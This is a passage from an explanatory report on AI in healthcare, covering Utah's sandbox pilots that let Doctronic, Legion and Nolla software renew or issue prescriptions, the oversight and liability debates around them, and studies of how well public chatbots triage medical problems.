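Consent in these conditions still matters, and it would be patronising to tell a person who wants opioid medication this afternoon that their consent isn't real. But it shows only that the visit is better than what the person would otherwise have had, not that Medi-Cal has met its duty to them. Consent is weaker still for things the patient doesn't need, such as any use of the recording to improve the software. Always offering an in-person doctor, even after a wait, would make the choice more real and show how many patients prefer to wait.

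### Cuts to Medicaid

In *The Last Thing US Healthcare Needs Is an AI Takeover*, an essay in *The Nation*, Sariahmed and Shi (2026) ask who gains financially from AI in healthcare. The two doctors, who treat poor patients, think that questions about accuracy and ethics are too narrow. Both are organisers with the Nonviolent Medicaid Army, a group led by people who are on Medicaid or have been unfairly excluded from it. Their patients are losing Medicaid, food benefits and homes, and the doctors fear that enthusiasm for AI distracts from this. They also expect AI products to get worse once clinics depend on them, and they oppose giving AI companies a role in running Medicaid. They prefer the term "labor-replacing technology" to "labor-saving".

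The essay does not discuss Akido, and it offers little evidence that AI harms patients. But Mayerson has used the same cuts to argue for Akido's programme, saying in a press release quoted by Fierce Healthcare that "unprecedented cuts to Medicaid and Medicare" make new models of care necessary. Both sides expect less public money. Mayerson wants to provide more care with it, while Sariahmed and Shi think that promising to do so makes the cuts easier to accept.

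The cuts would affect Akido too, because its street programmes depend entirely on Medi-Cal and patients who lose coverage could lose Akido's care. The company has raised over $100 million from investors, who will expect a return. If Medi-Cal came to regard 350 patients per doctor as normal and cut its payments to match, the Los Angeles group that sends doctors and nurses to homeless patients might no longer be able to afford to do so.

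## Utah: AI that issues prescriptions under a state waiver

At Akido, a licensed provider approves every recommendation because California law requires it. Utah has agreed not to enforce its own version of that rule against a few companies. One of them, Nolla Health, began using AI in October 2026 to issue first prescriptions for acne. Another, Doctronic, uses AI to renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines. Its agreement with the state lets physicians gradually stop checking each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. But in the latest published accounts they were still approving every one, so nearly all the evidence from Utah comes from software supervised by doctors.

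### The waiver

In a regulatory sandbox, a government waives specified rules for a monitored trial period. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can work with the agency that regulates a field to relax a particular state rule for one company and one product. The first term lasts up to 12 months, and the state can extend it or end it early for any reason. Signing an agreement does not mean the state endorses the product.

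The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms for Doctronic. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The company already ran a free medical chatbot and sold video visits with doctors for $39. Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to act against the company for letting software authorise prescription renewals, and not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software handled. Patients keep all their existing legal remedies, and privacy law still applies.

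Another, less noticed exemption in the agreement frees Doctronic's software from Utah's requirement that telehealth providers create medical records, keep them and make them available to patients. The patient's own doctor may not hear about the renewal either, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). In Rwanda, health centres could not see what Babyl's clinicians had prescribed, and Utah could have prevented a similar gap by requiring a note to the patient's doctor.

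### How a renewal works

The patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks them against Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. If the network shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a Utah-licensed physician.

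The patient then answers questions about why they take the drug, whether it is working, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any laboratory tests that were due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it passes the case to a physician. The patient can ask for a human at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and can send it back to one of the company's physicians. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal in the early phase, according to IT Brief UK.

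The signed list has 192 drugs, from blood pressure tablets and antidepressants to vitamins. The state later removed two, the heart rhythm drug flecainide and a headache medicine containing the sedative butalbital. Controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics were never on the list. The software cannot start a drug or change a dose.

### Removing the physician in stages

Press accounts of the review stages differ, partly because the state changed the rules. Under the signed agreement, a physician approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after the pharmacy receives it. From then on, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The Office later lengthened the first stage by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines, and it must approve each group's move to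 the second stage. If the groups are the nine drug classes in the signed list, physicians will check 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches the second stage.

This arrangement should expose common faults before many patients are affected, but it is much less likely to expose rare ones. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 would seriously harm the patient. A batch of 250 would then have a 78% chance of containing no such case, and 1,250 renewals would have a 29% chance. When a batch does contain one, the reviewing physician still has to recognise it from the software's notes.

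The signed agreement also doesn't set passing scores for what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the software. The makers of the retinal software, by contrast, had to beat thresholds fixed before their trial began. Utah has since written figures into its agreements with other companies.

### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them. A second physician reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two agreed with 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians thought 69% of the cases the software passed to them needed a human.

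The table converts these percentages into cases per 1,000 requests.

| Software's decision | Physicians' verdict | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second agreed with the software | 43 |
| Renew | Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a physician | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Physician thought this too cautious | 87 |

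The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small. The Office has begun an independent review.

The 97% agreement rate also favors the software, because the second physician read only the cases the first had objected to. That second review could raise the rate but never lower it. Of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician objected to nine, and the second sided with the software on six of those. If the second physician had read the other 91 and been as strict as the first, we would expect about six new objections, leaving about 85 renewals that both approved.

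Most renewal requests are reasonable, so agreement is easy to achieve. A program that renewed everything without asking any questions would have matched the first physician in about 742 of the 1,000 cases (655 plus 87). Doctronic's software matched in 848, which is a real improvement but a much smaller one than 91% or 97% suggests.

The physicians also saw only the information the software had gathered. They could notice some gaps, and TechTarget reports that their requests included laboratory results, but they could not tell when a patient had forgotten to mention a fall.

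Doctronic's application to the state had also relied on agreement with clinicians. In the company's own study of 500 urgent-care visits, the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The lower figure in Utah came from a different task, but it is still a reason to be wary when a company first presents such results.

*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the results "very reasonable" and quoted the state's view that overcaution is welcome in a new system. That view has some merit, because Doctronic arranged a telehealth appointment when the software declined to renew, so a cautious mistake took some of the patient's time but did not leave them without care. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Doing so would reduce the 87 and probably increase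 the 22.

### What the state knows about safety and benefit

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after the system had operated for about three months. By then, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the cases in which physicians disagreed with its software as minor to moderate risk at most. An outside security test found potential weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misusing the system, though the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

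The Office wrote that it "does not yet have robust evidence" of benefits. It had heard favourable anecdotes about service in several languages, round-the-clock access and more thorough history-taking, but had postponed most measures of benefit to later phases, when it would know more about safety. Testing safety first makes sense for a new drug, but the state is running this pilot because it expects better access to medicines to outweigh any added risk, and it has so far measured only the risk.

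### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, called for the programme's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the software was in use. The board argued that every refill is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the drug still works, and that a patient who keeps refilling without these checks may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the call for suspension.

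The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They said the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician still reviewed every renewal. They invited the board to look at the data and comment on future proposals, and the two sides have since set up a joint working group.

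The officials' argument applies only to the first phase. If a doctor checks everything, the doctor provides the standard of care, whatever the software does. The board was mostly worried about the later phases, for which the state would need evidence of how the software performs on its own.

The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board's chair with the same concern. It accepted that physicians were reviewing renewals in advance for now, but objected to the plan to end this advance review. It argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently across different kinds of patient. A refill request may also be when someone discovers that a patient's illness is getting worse.

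The board did win changes. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed stricter rules for several drugs that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised. For example, patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a physician at about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. The removal of flecainide also came from this memorandum. The original vetting had allowed this heart drug, but six months into the agreement the state considered it too risky.

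### Whether ordinary renewals are a fair comparison

The memorandum contains the state's fullest defence of the pilot. Critics wanted Doctronic to read each patient's medical record before renewing a prescription. The Office replied that many ordinary renewals happen without this step. In busy practices, a covering clinician often approves refill requests from a queue with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. A Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or for the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation.

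This is a strong answer to the board, which described how a refill should work. The AI should be compared with current practice, and the state is probably right that many refills get only a glance.

The Office also acknowledged weaknesses in its comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them, but the software has neither advantage. It is also used for long-term illness, where a doctor learns most from earlier results. Drug Topics (2026) points out that the software can ask whether a blood pressure tablet is working but cannot take a reading.

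The Office's reassurance about the drug list is weaker. The memorandum describes the list as leaving out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, which the memorandum itself gives as an example of a drug for which recent kidney results are relevant. The Office recommended a compromise under which Doctronic must encourage patients to share their records or take a free video visit, and must ask patients who refuse both why.

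### Who is liable

The state says a harmed patient can sue as usual. A licensed physician is the prescriber of record on every prescription, and each company must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself. Drug Topics reports that Doctronic has accepted that it and its physicians are liable for problems the AI causes.

Doctronic's terms of service contradicted this when the Office read them. They stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In the May memorandum, the Office called for removing the malpractice waiver and said the cap should not apply to renewals under the pilot. It now says companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

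A court might still have difficulty assigning liability, because in the later phases the prescriber of record will be a physician who never looked at the case. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company behind an AI would bear the responsibility that a signing doctor normally has. Almost no such claims have reached the courts.

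*Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, praises the sandbox for defining responsibility in advance, so that clinicians can take part without risking their licences. But under this protection, the Division has promised not to discipline a physician solely for putting their name to thousands of renewals and ignoring them. The Office's public answers describe the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the text it signed. The threat of a lawsuit remains and may be enough to make Doctronic careful, but most harm from an outdated prescription is slow and hard to prove.

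### The FDA's position

A state can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press reported in July 2026 (*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*) that federal law, like state law, technically does not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, described open legal questions about the pilot in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The software may be a medical device, in which case it may need the FDA's permission before use. It is also uncertain whether federal law allows anyone but a licensed human to prescribe.

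Utah's Office says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority, and Doctronic's agreement makes the company responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. In practice, Doctronic has had to satisfy only the state for software that renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, while a company whose program only looks for diabetic eye disease had to run a trial for the FDA. The FDA has held back without issuing a ruling, so a later administration could take a different view of products that thousands of patients by then rely on.

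### The later pilots

Legion Health's agreement covers only renewals of psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy justifies the agreement by citing a shortage of mental health care, which it says leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate access. The AI cannot renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must hand the patient over to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

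Nolla's pilot is a bigger step because the AI makes the diagnosis. Adults in Utah send pictures of their face and answer questions through an app. The app costs from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from approved creams and gels, such as tretinoin and clindamycin. It must refuse or refer people who are pregnant or breastfeeding or who have severe acne. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

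| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renews about 190 medicines | Renews psychiatric medicines | Diagnoses acne and issues first prescriptions |
| Physicians approve in advance | 250 prescriptions in each medicine group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review afterwards | Every renewal for a further 1,000 patients, in the signed text | Next 1,000 requests | Second stage of 500 patients |
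| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed text | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

Physicians can disagree with Legion's software at most four times in the first 250 requests and nine times in the next 1,000. Doctronic's results, 91% and 97% agreement, would have failed that test, though the two companies may count agreement differently. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its AI's treatment recommendations, so its software would pass if it did as well as before. The state also requires it to refuse every case it should, which is probably the more useful test.

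Sources disagree about Nolla's later reviews. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. The Office's published answers, which cover all pilots of this kind, describe weekly reviews followed by a monthly sample of at least 10%. They also require two independent physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage.

Two more pilots had not started as of early October 2026. In one, August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and in the other, Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's experiment. If they give the software access to their records, it could check the laboratory results that Doctronic's reviewers had asked for. The state now also sends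 new proposals to outside evaluators.

Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months into the partnership, and its initial term ended in October 2026. The Office has said that continuing would require a decision.

The next tasks may involve more diagnosis. In a March interview with Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the Office's director, Zach Boyd, named pink eye and urinary tract infections as examples of routine work AI might do. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle has mentioned strep throat. The company has talked to regulators in Arizona. Separately, a federal agency is paying for work on AI agents for heart disease.

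### Two different arguments for the pilot

Utah's officials say the pilot meets the standard of care because a physician checks every renewal. In its proposal, which is part of its agreement with the state, Doctronic aims for the AI itself to match ordinary care, a more ambitious goal than being better than no visit. If the AI achieves this, the state doesn't need to show that doctors are scarce, because the software would be acceptable for everybody, including patients with an excellent family doctor. So far the evidence consists of the AI's agreement with the company's own physicians in a small sample, which is not enough to show that it matches ordinary care.

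The state also justifies the pilot by need. The Utah Department of Commerce's January news release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), presented it as a way to close gaps in access. The May memorandum cites estimates that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. The second figure overstates what faster renewals could achieve. Pavelle himself attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, and that share includes people who cannot afford the drug. The software does not help them or people who forget to take their medicine.

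Doctronic has cited the average wait for a new patient's first appointment, about 26 days in large cities, according to Medical Economics (2026). But a patient who already has a doctor can usually get a renewal by phone or message, without an appointment. The wait matters to people who have lost their doctor or moved, like the woman in Boston who ran short of blood pressure tablets. A $4 renewal is plainly useful to them, though some could get a month's supply from a pharmacist or pay for a video visit.

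Doctronic only renews existing prescriptions, so it cannot help the people with the least access to care, such as someone with undiagnosed high blood pressure. Legion likewise treats only people whose depression has already been diagnosed. Nolla accepts new patients, but for a condition that is seldom dangerous and that people can partly treat with over-the-counter products.

### Whether anyone has measured who uses it

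Whether the pilot does more good than harm depends on who uses it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that among 1,000 people who would otherwise run out of their medicine, the software prevents 20 serious illnesses. Among 1,000 whose own clinic would have renewed it, the software causes two, because the clinic would have seen a bad test result and changed the dose. The pilot then does more good than harm only if more than one user in 11 would otherwise run out. At 22%, it is clearly worthwhile. At 3%, it does harm overall, although each renewal looks reasonable to a reviewer.

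Nobody has published the actual share of users who have no doctor. In the news release, the state promised to track patient access. The Office and Doctronic later agreed to collect safety data first and examine the effects on particular groups of patients afterwards. Doctronic must report monthly figures that include renewals approved, renewals denied and agreement with physicians, but not whether the user has a doctor. The Office wrote in May that an "unknown self-selection bias in users" made it hard to judge the service's safety and effectiveness.

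Experience elsewhere suggests that Doctronic's users may not be mainly people in need. Babylon's London patients were younger, richer and healthier than average, and its older patients in Rwanda needed help to register. Doctronic's users have to prove their identity online and photograph a label. Pavelle says many return for second and third prescriptions, and that the software handles people with several conditions well. Those who return may be the people who need it, or well-organised patients who prefer an app to phoning their clinic.

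The state could cheaply find out whether Doctronic's users have other ways to renew their prescriptions. Doctronic could ask each user whether they have a clinician who would renew the drug, how soon that clinician could do it, and how many tablets they have left. The software already checks Surescripts, whose dispensing records show when patients collected earlier supplies. To see whether the service keeps people on their medicines, analysts could compare the gaps between users' refills before and after they joined with the gaps among similar patients who did not join. The Office has recommended that Doctronic ask patients why they decline to share their records, which would be a small start because one of the suggested answers is that the patient has no previous provider.

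## People who ask a general chatbot instead of a doctor

Nobody has published how many of Doctronic's users in Utah could have seen a doctor instead, but pollsters have asked nearly the same question of people who use general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, for health questions. Far more people use chatbots this way than use any of the services described so far, although no health authority chose them to replace visits and no clinician checks their answers.

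### How many people ask, and why

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health every day. OpenAI argues from its data that AI helps where care is missing. It counts about 580,000 health messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. But people who live far from a hospital may still have a family doctor. OpenAI also says that seven in ten American health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. A clinic open during those hours on weekdays is closed for 73% of the week, though people are asleep for part of that time.

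In February and March 2026, a poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 32% of American adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. A second KFF (2026) poll, in May, found that 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. In a YouGov survey, only 8% of Americans said they turn to AI first.

Speed was the most common motive in KFF's first poll, with 65% of users calling it a major reason. Cost was also a factor, with 19% saying they could not afford to see a provider, a share that rose to 32% among those with incomes below $40,000. Another reason was access, as 18% of users, and 38% of those under 30, said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. So about 6% of all American adults turned to AI largely because of cost, and about 6% largely because they had no provider or couldn't get an appointment, with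 some people in both groups.

### Visits that people skip

The argument for AI as a substitute is about people who cannot get a visit, but some users skip a visit because of AI advice. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a late-2025 Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults. Among those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 16% did so because they could not access a provider and 14% because they could not pay for a visit. But 14% also said that AI advice had led them to skip a visit that month. The survey question, reproduced in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, asked about a provider "you otherwise would have seen", so these people presumably could have had a visit. Their share is about the same as the share who could not access a provider or the share who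 could not pay, although some people may be in more than one group.

Gallup converts the 14% into 14 million adults, which would require about 100 million recent users. But the same survey found that only a quarter of adults, roughly 65 million people, had ever used AI for health, so the percentage is more reliable than the total.

People in Britain do the same, even though everyone there has the right to a GP. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports that 15% of 2,093 adults surveyed had used a chatbot instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. A quarter of those who used chatbots for health gave long NHS waits as one of their top three reasons, and 39% weren't sure their problem was serious enough for a GP. About three-quarters said a chatbot had encouraged them to seek professional care, but 21% had decided against seeking it because of something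 a chatbot said.

Skipping a visit can be the right decision. Someone with a cold who stays home saves money and leaves an appointment for a sicker person. In KFF's first poll, 42% of those who asked AI about their physical health and 58% of those who asked about their mental health did not follow up with a professional. The poll did not separate questions about vitamins from questions about chest pain, so it cannot show how many of these people needed care.

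### The Oxford study

A chatbot can only help someone decide whether to seek care if they can get a good answer out of it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best response to each from five options, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

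Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, then chose one of the five responses and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three chatbots: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most relied on a web search or their own knowledge.

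The researchers also gave the chatbots the full scenarios directly. The table shows how well the chatbots did with those scenarios, and how often they mentioned a relevant condition when a participant described the problem instead.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
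| Chose the right response when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The participants' own final answers were much worse. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right response. The control group chose the right response about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

Participants lost much of the benefit of the chatbots' knowledge at two points. First, they often described their problem incompletely. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the participant's first message left out important facts in 16 of them. Only seven of those 16 participants added symptoms later. The larger loss came when participants chose their final answer. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but at most half as many participants included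 one in their answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were poor at picking the right ones.

The chatbots also made mistakes. Two participants described the headache, a sign of bleeding around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

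Most medical AI studies compare software with a clinician, but Bean and colleagues compared chatbots with what people would otherwise use on their own, which is a more useful comparison for people without a doctor. The 2024 chatbots neither measurably improved nor measurably worsened decisions about where to seek care, and both groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *AI in primary care*, concluded that chatbots are not ready to be the public's first point of contact and are unlikely to make up for staff shortages.

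The participants were not ill, however, and they had the facts written out for them. A person in real pain might try harder, or might be too frightened to type clearly. A control group today would also struggle to avoid AI, since many search engines now put an AI summary above their results.

### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote each scenario once with only symptoms and history and once with test results or examination findings added. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, which produced 960 answers.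 Three doctors had decided whether each patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department at once.

ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency in 33 of its 64 answers about emergencies (52%), advising a medical visit within 24 to 48 hours. All 64 answers were about either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one answer, the chatbot identified a build-up of carbon dioxide in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated this as less serious because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

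In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery, the chatbot sent all 128 cases to the emergency department. Across both tests, it made 33 errors in 192 answers, or 17%. The 52% error rate therefore applies to two illnesses that are dangerous because the patient may get worse quickly, and is weak evidence about emergencies in general.

The chatbot's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline, also appeared inconsistently. In one scenario, a 27-year-old patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 versions that gave only symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal blood results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

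The chatbot's errors pushed both emergencies and patients who could have stayed at home towards an ordinary doctor's appointment. It delayed emergencies to a visit within two days, and it told 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to get medical care, mostly at a scheduled visit. The recommended urgency did not change significantly when the patient mentioned trouble with insurance, transport or time off work, so the chatbot did not obviously apply a lower standard to such patients. But people without a doctor will find the advice to see one the hardest to follow.

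### Whether the test format caused the errors

An OpenAI spokesperson told news media in February 2026 that the company welcomed independent research, but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Independent researchers have challenged the study on similar grounds, including Coiera, who had also criticised Babylon's claims. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that Ramaswamy and colleagues made the chatbot answer with one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions, which is not how people use chatbots.

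The researchers ran the 60 original cases through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original format, the models underrated the urgency in 17% of their answers to the four emergency cases. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the rewritten cases by choosing a letter, it was 21%. All the free answers that underrated the urgency recommended care the same day, which the scoring counted as less than an emergency. Many also told the patient what to check and when to go to hospital.

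An earlier experiment with a different asthma case had the opposite result. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that testing one format is not enough to establish how often a chatbot misses emergencies. They did not have access to ChatGPT Health, so they did not show that its 52% rate of missed emergencies was wrong.

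Two further tests used other written cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, found that ChatGPT-5.5 underrated 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the 15 chatbots, tested on 112 cases, underrated emergencies 23 times in total. They stated high confidence in all 23 answers, so a user could not have spotted the errors from the stated confidence.

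### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The six models in the replication chose an acceptable level of urgency in 82% of the 60 cases, compared with 56% for Bean's three chatbots working alone. The two tests used different cases and scales, and the newer one often accepted either of two answers. The models have probably improved, but the comparison doesn't show by how much.

None of these tests of 2026 models involved human users, so they cannot show whether people now get more out of a chatbot. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. They also replaced the participants with an LLM playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than the humans, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios the humans found hard. A developer who tests only with simulated patients could miss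 the difficulties real users have.

A chatbot that interviews the patient, as Google's AMIE did in Boston, could collect some of the facts that patients leave out. But in Boston a doctor then read AMIE's list of possible diagnoses and saw the patient. Someone at home would have to pick the right diagnosis from the list and act on it, the step where accuracy fell most among Bean's participants.

### Chatbots and doctors in China

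Bean's participants had web search and a free health service as alternatives. In many countries the alternative is a poorly trained clinician, and a chatbot may compare much better there. Si, Meng and colleagues tested this in China in *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases*. They trained healthy people to act as patients with either asthma or unstable angina, a type of chest pain that can precede a heart attack. The actors followed a script and answered every question consistently.

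Between December 2023 and April 2024, the actors held 384 consultations with ERNIE Bot, a popular chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. In 2025 the researchers added 40 consultations each with GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and 40 visits to primary care doctors in Luohe, a city in central China. They checked all the answers against Chinese guidelines.

| | Luohe doctors | ERNIE Bot | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
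|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct diagnosis | 25.0% | 77.3% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Recommended a suitable drug | 10.0% | 94.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordered an unnecessary test | 35.0% | 91.9% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Recommended an unsuitable drug | 20.0% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Drugs per patient, on average | 0.7 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

A chatbot got credit if any of its diagnoses or drugs was right, so longer lists improved its score but also gave it more chances to recommend something useless. When Si and colleagues counted only the first diagnosis and the first drug, ERNIE Bot got the diagnosis right 55.5% of the time and the drug 86.2% of the time, still far ahead of the doctors. Its shares of unnecessary tests and drugs were then similar to theirs. But a patient sees the whole list and may buy everything on it, and four or five drugs instead of one could be a serious expense for a family that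 pays for its own medicine.

The doctors' low scores may partly reflect the method. A doctor who listened to a healthy actor's chest would hear no wheeze, which might count against asthma. The sample was also small, so the doctors' true rate of correct diagnosis could be anywhere from 11% to 39%. But Si and colleagues cite similar studies in China, India and Kenya in which primary care providers reached the right diagnosis in 12% to 52% of visits.

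A first diagnosis that is right 55% of the time would be poor for a good family doctor, but the doctors in Luohe were right only half as often. So the same chatbot could be a bad substitute for a doctor in London but an improvement in Luohe. The comparison favors the chatbot in one respect, because the actors knew their symptoms by heart, while Bean's participants often left important ones out. A doctor in the room can notice some of what a patient fails to mention.

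ERNIE Bot also treated patients differently according to age and wealth. It diagnosed 82.3% of the 65-year-olds correctly and 72.4% of the 55-year-olds. It recommended an average of 4.5 drugs to patients who said they were well off and 3.7 to those who said they were poor, and it ordered slightly more tests for the wealthier group. Much of the extra treatment was unnecessary, so the poorer patients were not clearly worse off, unlike the Medicaid patients in whom image-reading software missed disease more often. There were no significant differences by sex or between urban and rural patients. The study did not make these comparisons for the other two chatbots.

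Si and Chen (2025) concluded in *The promise and peril of AI chatbots in healthcare* that chatbots could widen access where people lack reliable primary care, but that without oversight they could raise costs, harm patients and worsen inequality.

### A sign of failing access, or a reason to allow it

A commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, summarised in GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026), argues that people's growing reliance on chatbots reflects health systems' failure to provide access, and not simply a preference for the technology. On this view, a health ministry should treat heavy chatbot use, like a long waiting list, as evidence of poor access.

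The surveys suggest that some people use chatbots because they have poor access to care. If that were the main cause, people without insurance should use chatbots more than others. KFF found that they do for mental health (30% against 14%), but not for physical health. Most users gave speed as a major reason, which may or may not reflect poor access. Someone who wants an answer at 10 p.m. might be impatient, or might be a shift worker who can't visit a clinic during the day.

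Others argue that forbidding chatbots to give medical advice would leave people with less help. OpenAI concedes that AI will not by itself reopen a closed hospital, but argues that it can help people in underserved areas understand information and prepare for care. It gives the example of a woman in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision, which the family blamed on fatigue. ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke, and the mother went to hospital. OpenAI has reason to choose favorable examples, but a ban would have prevented this warning.

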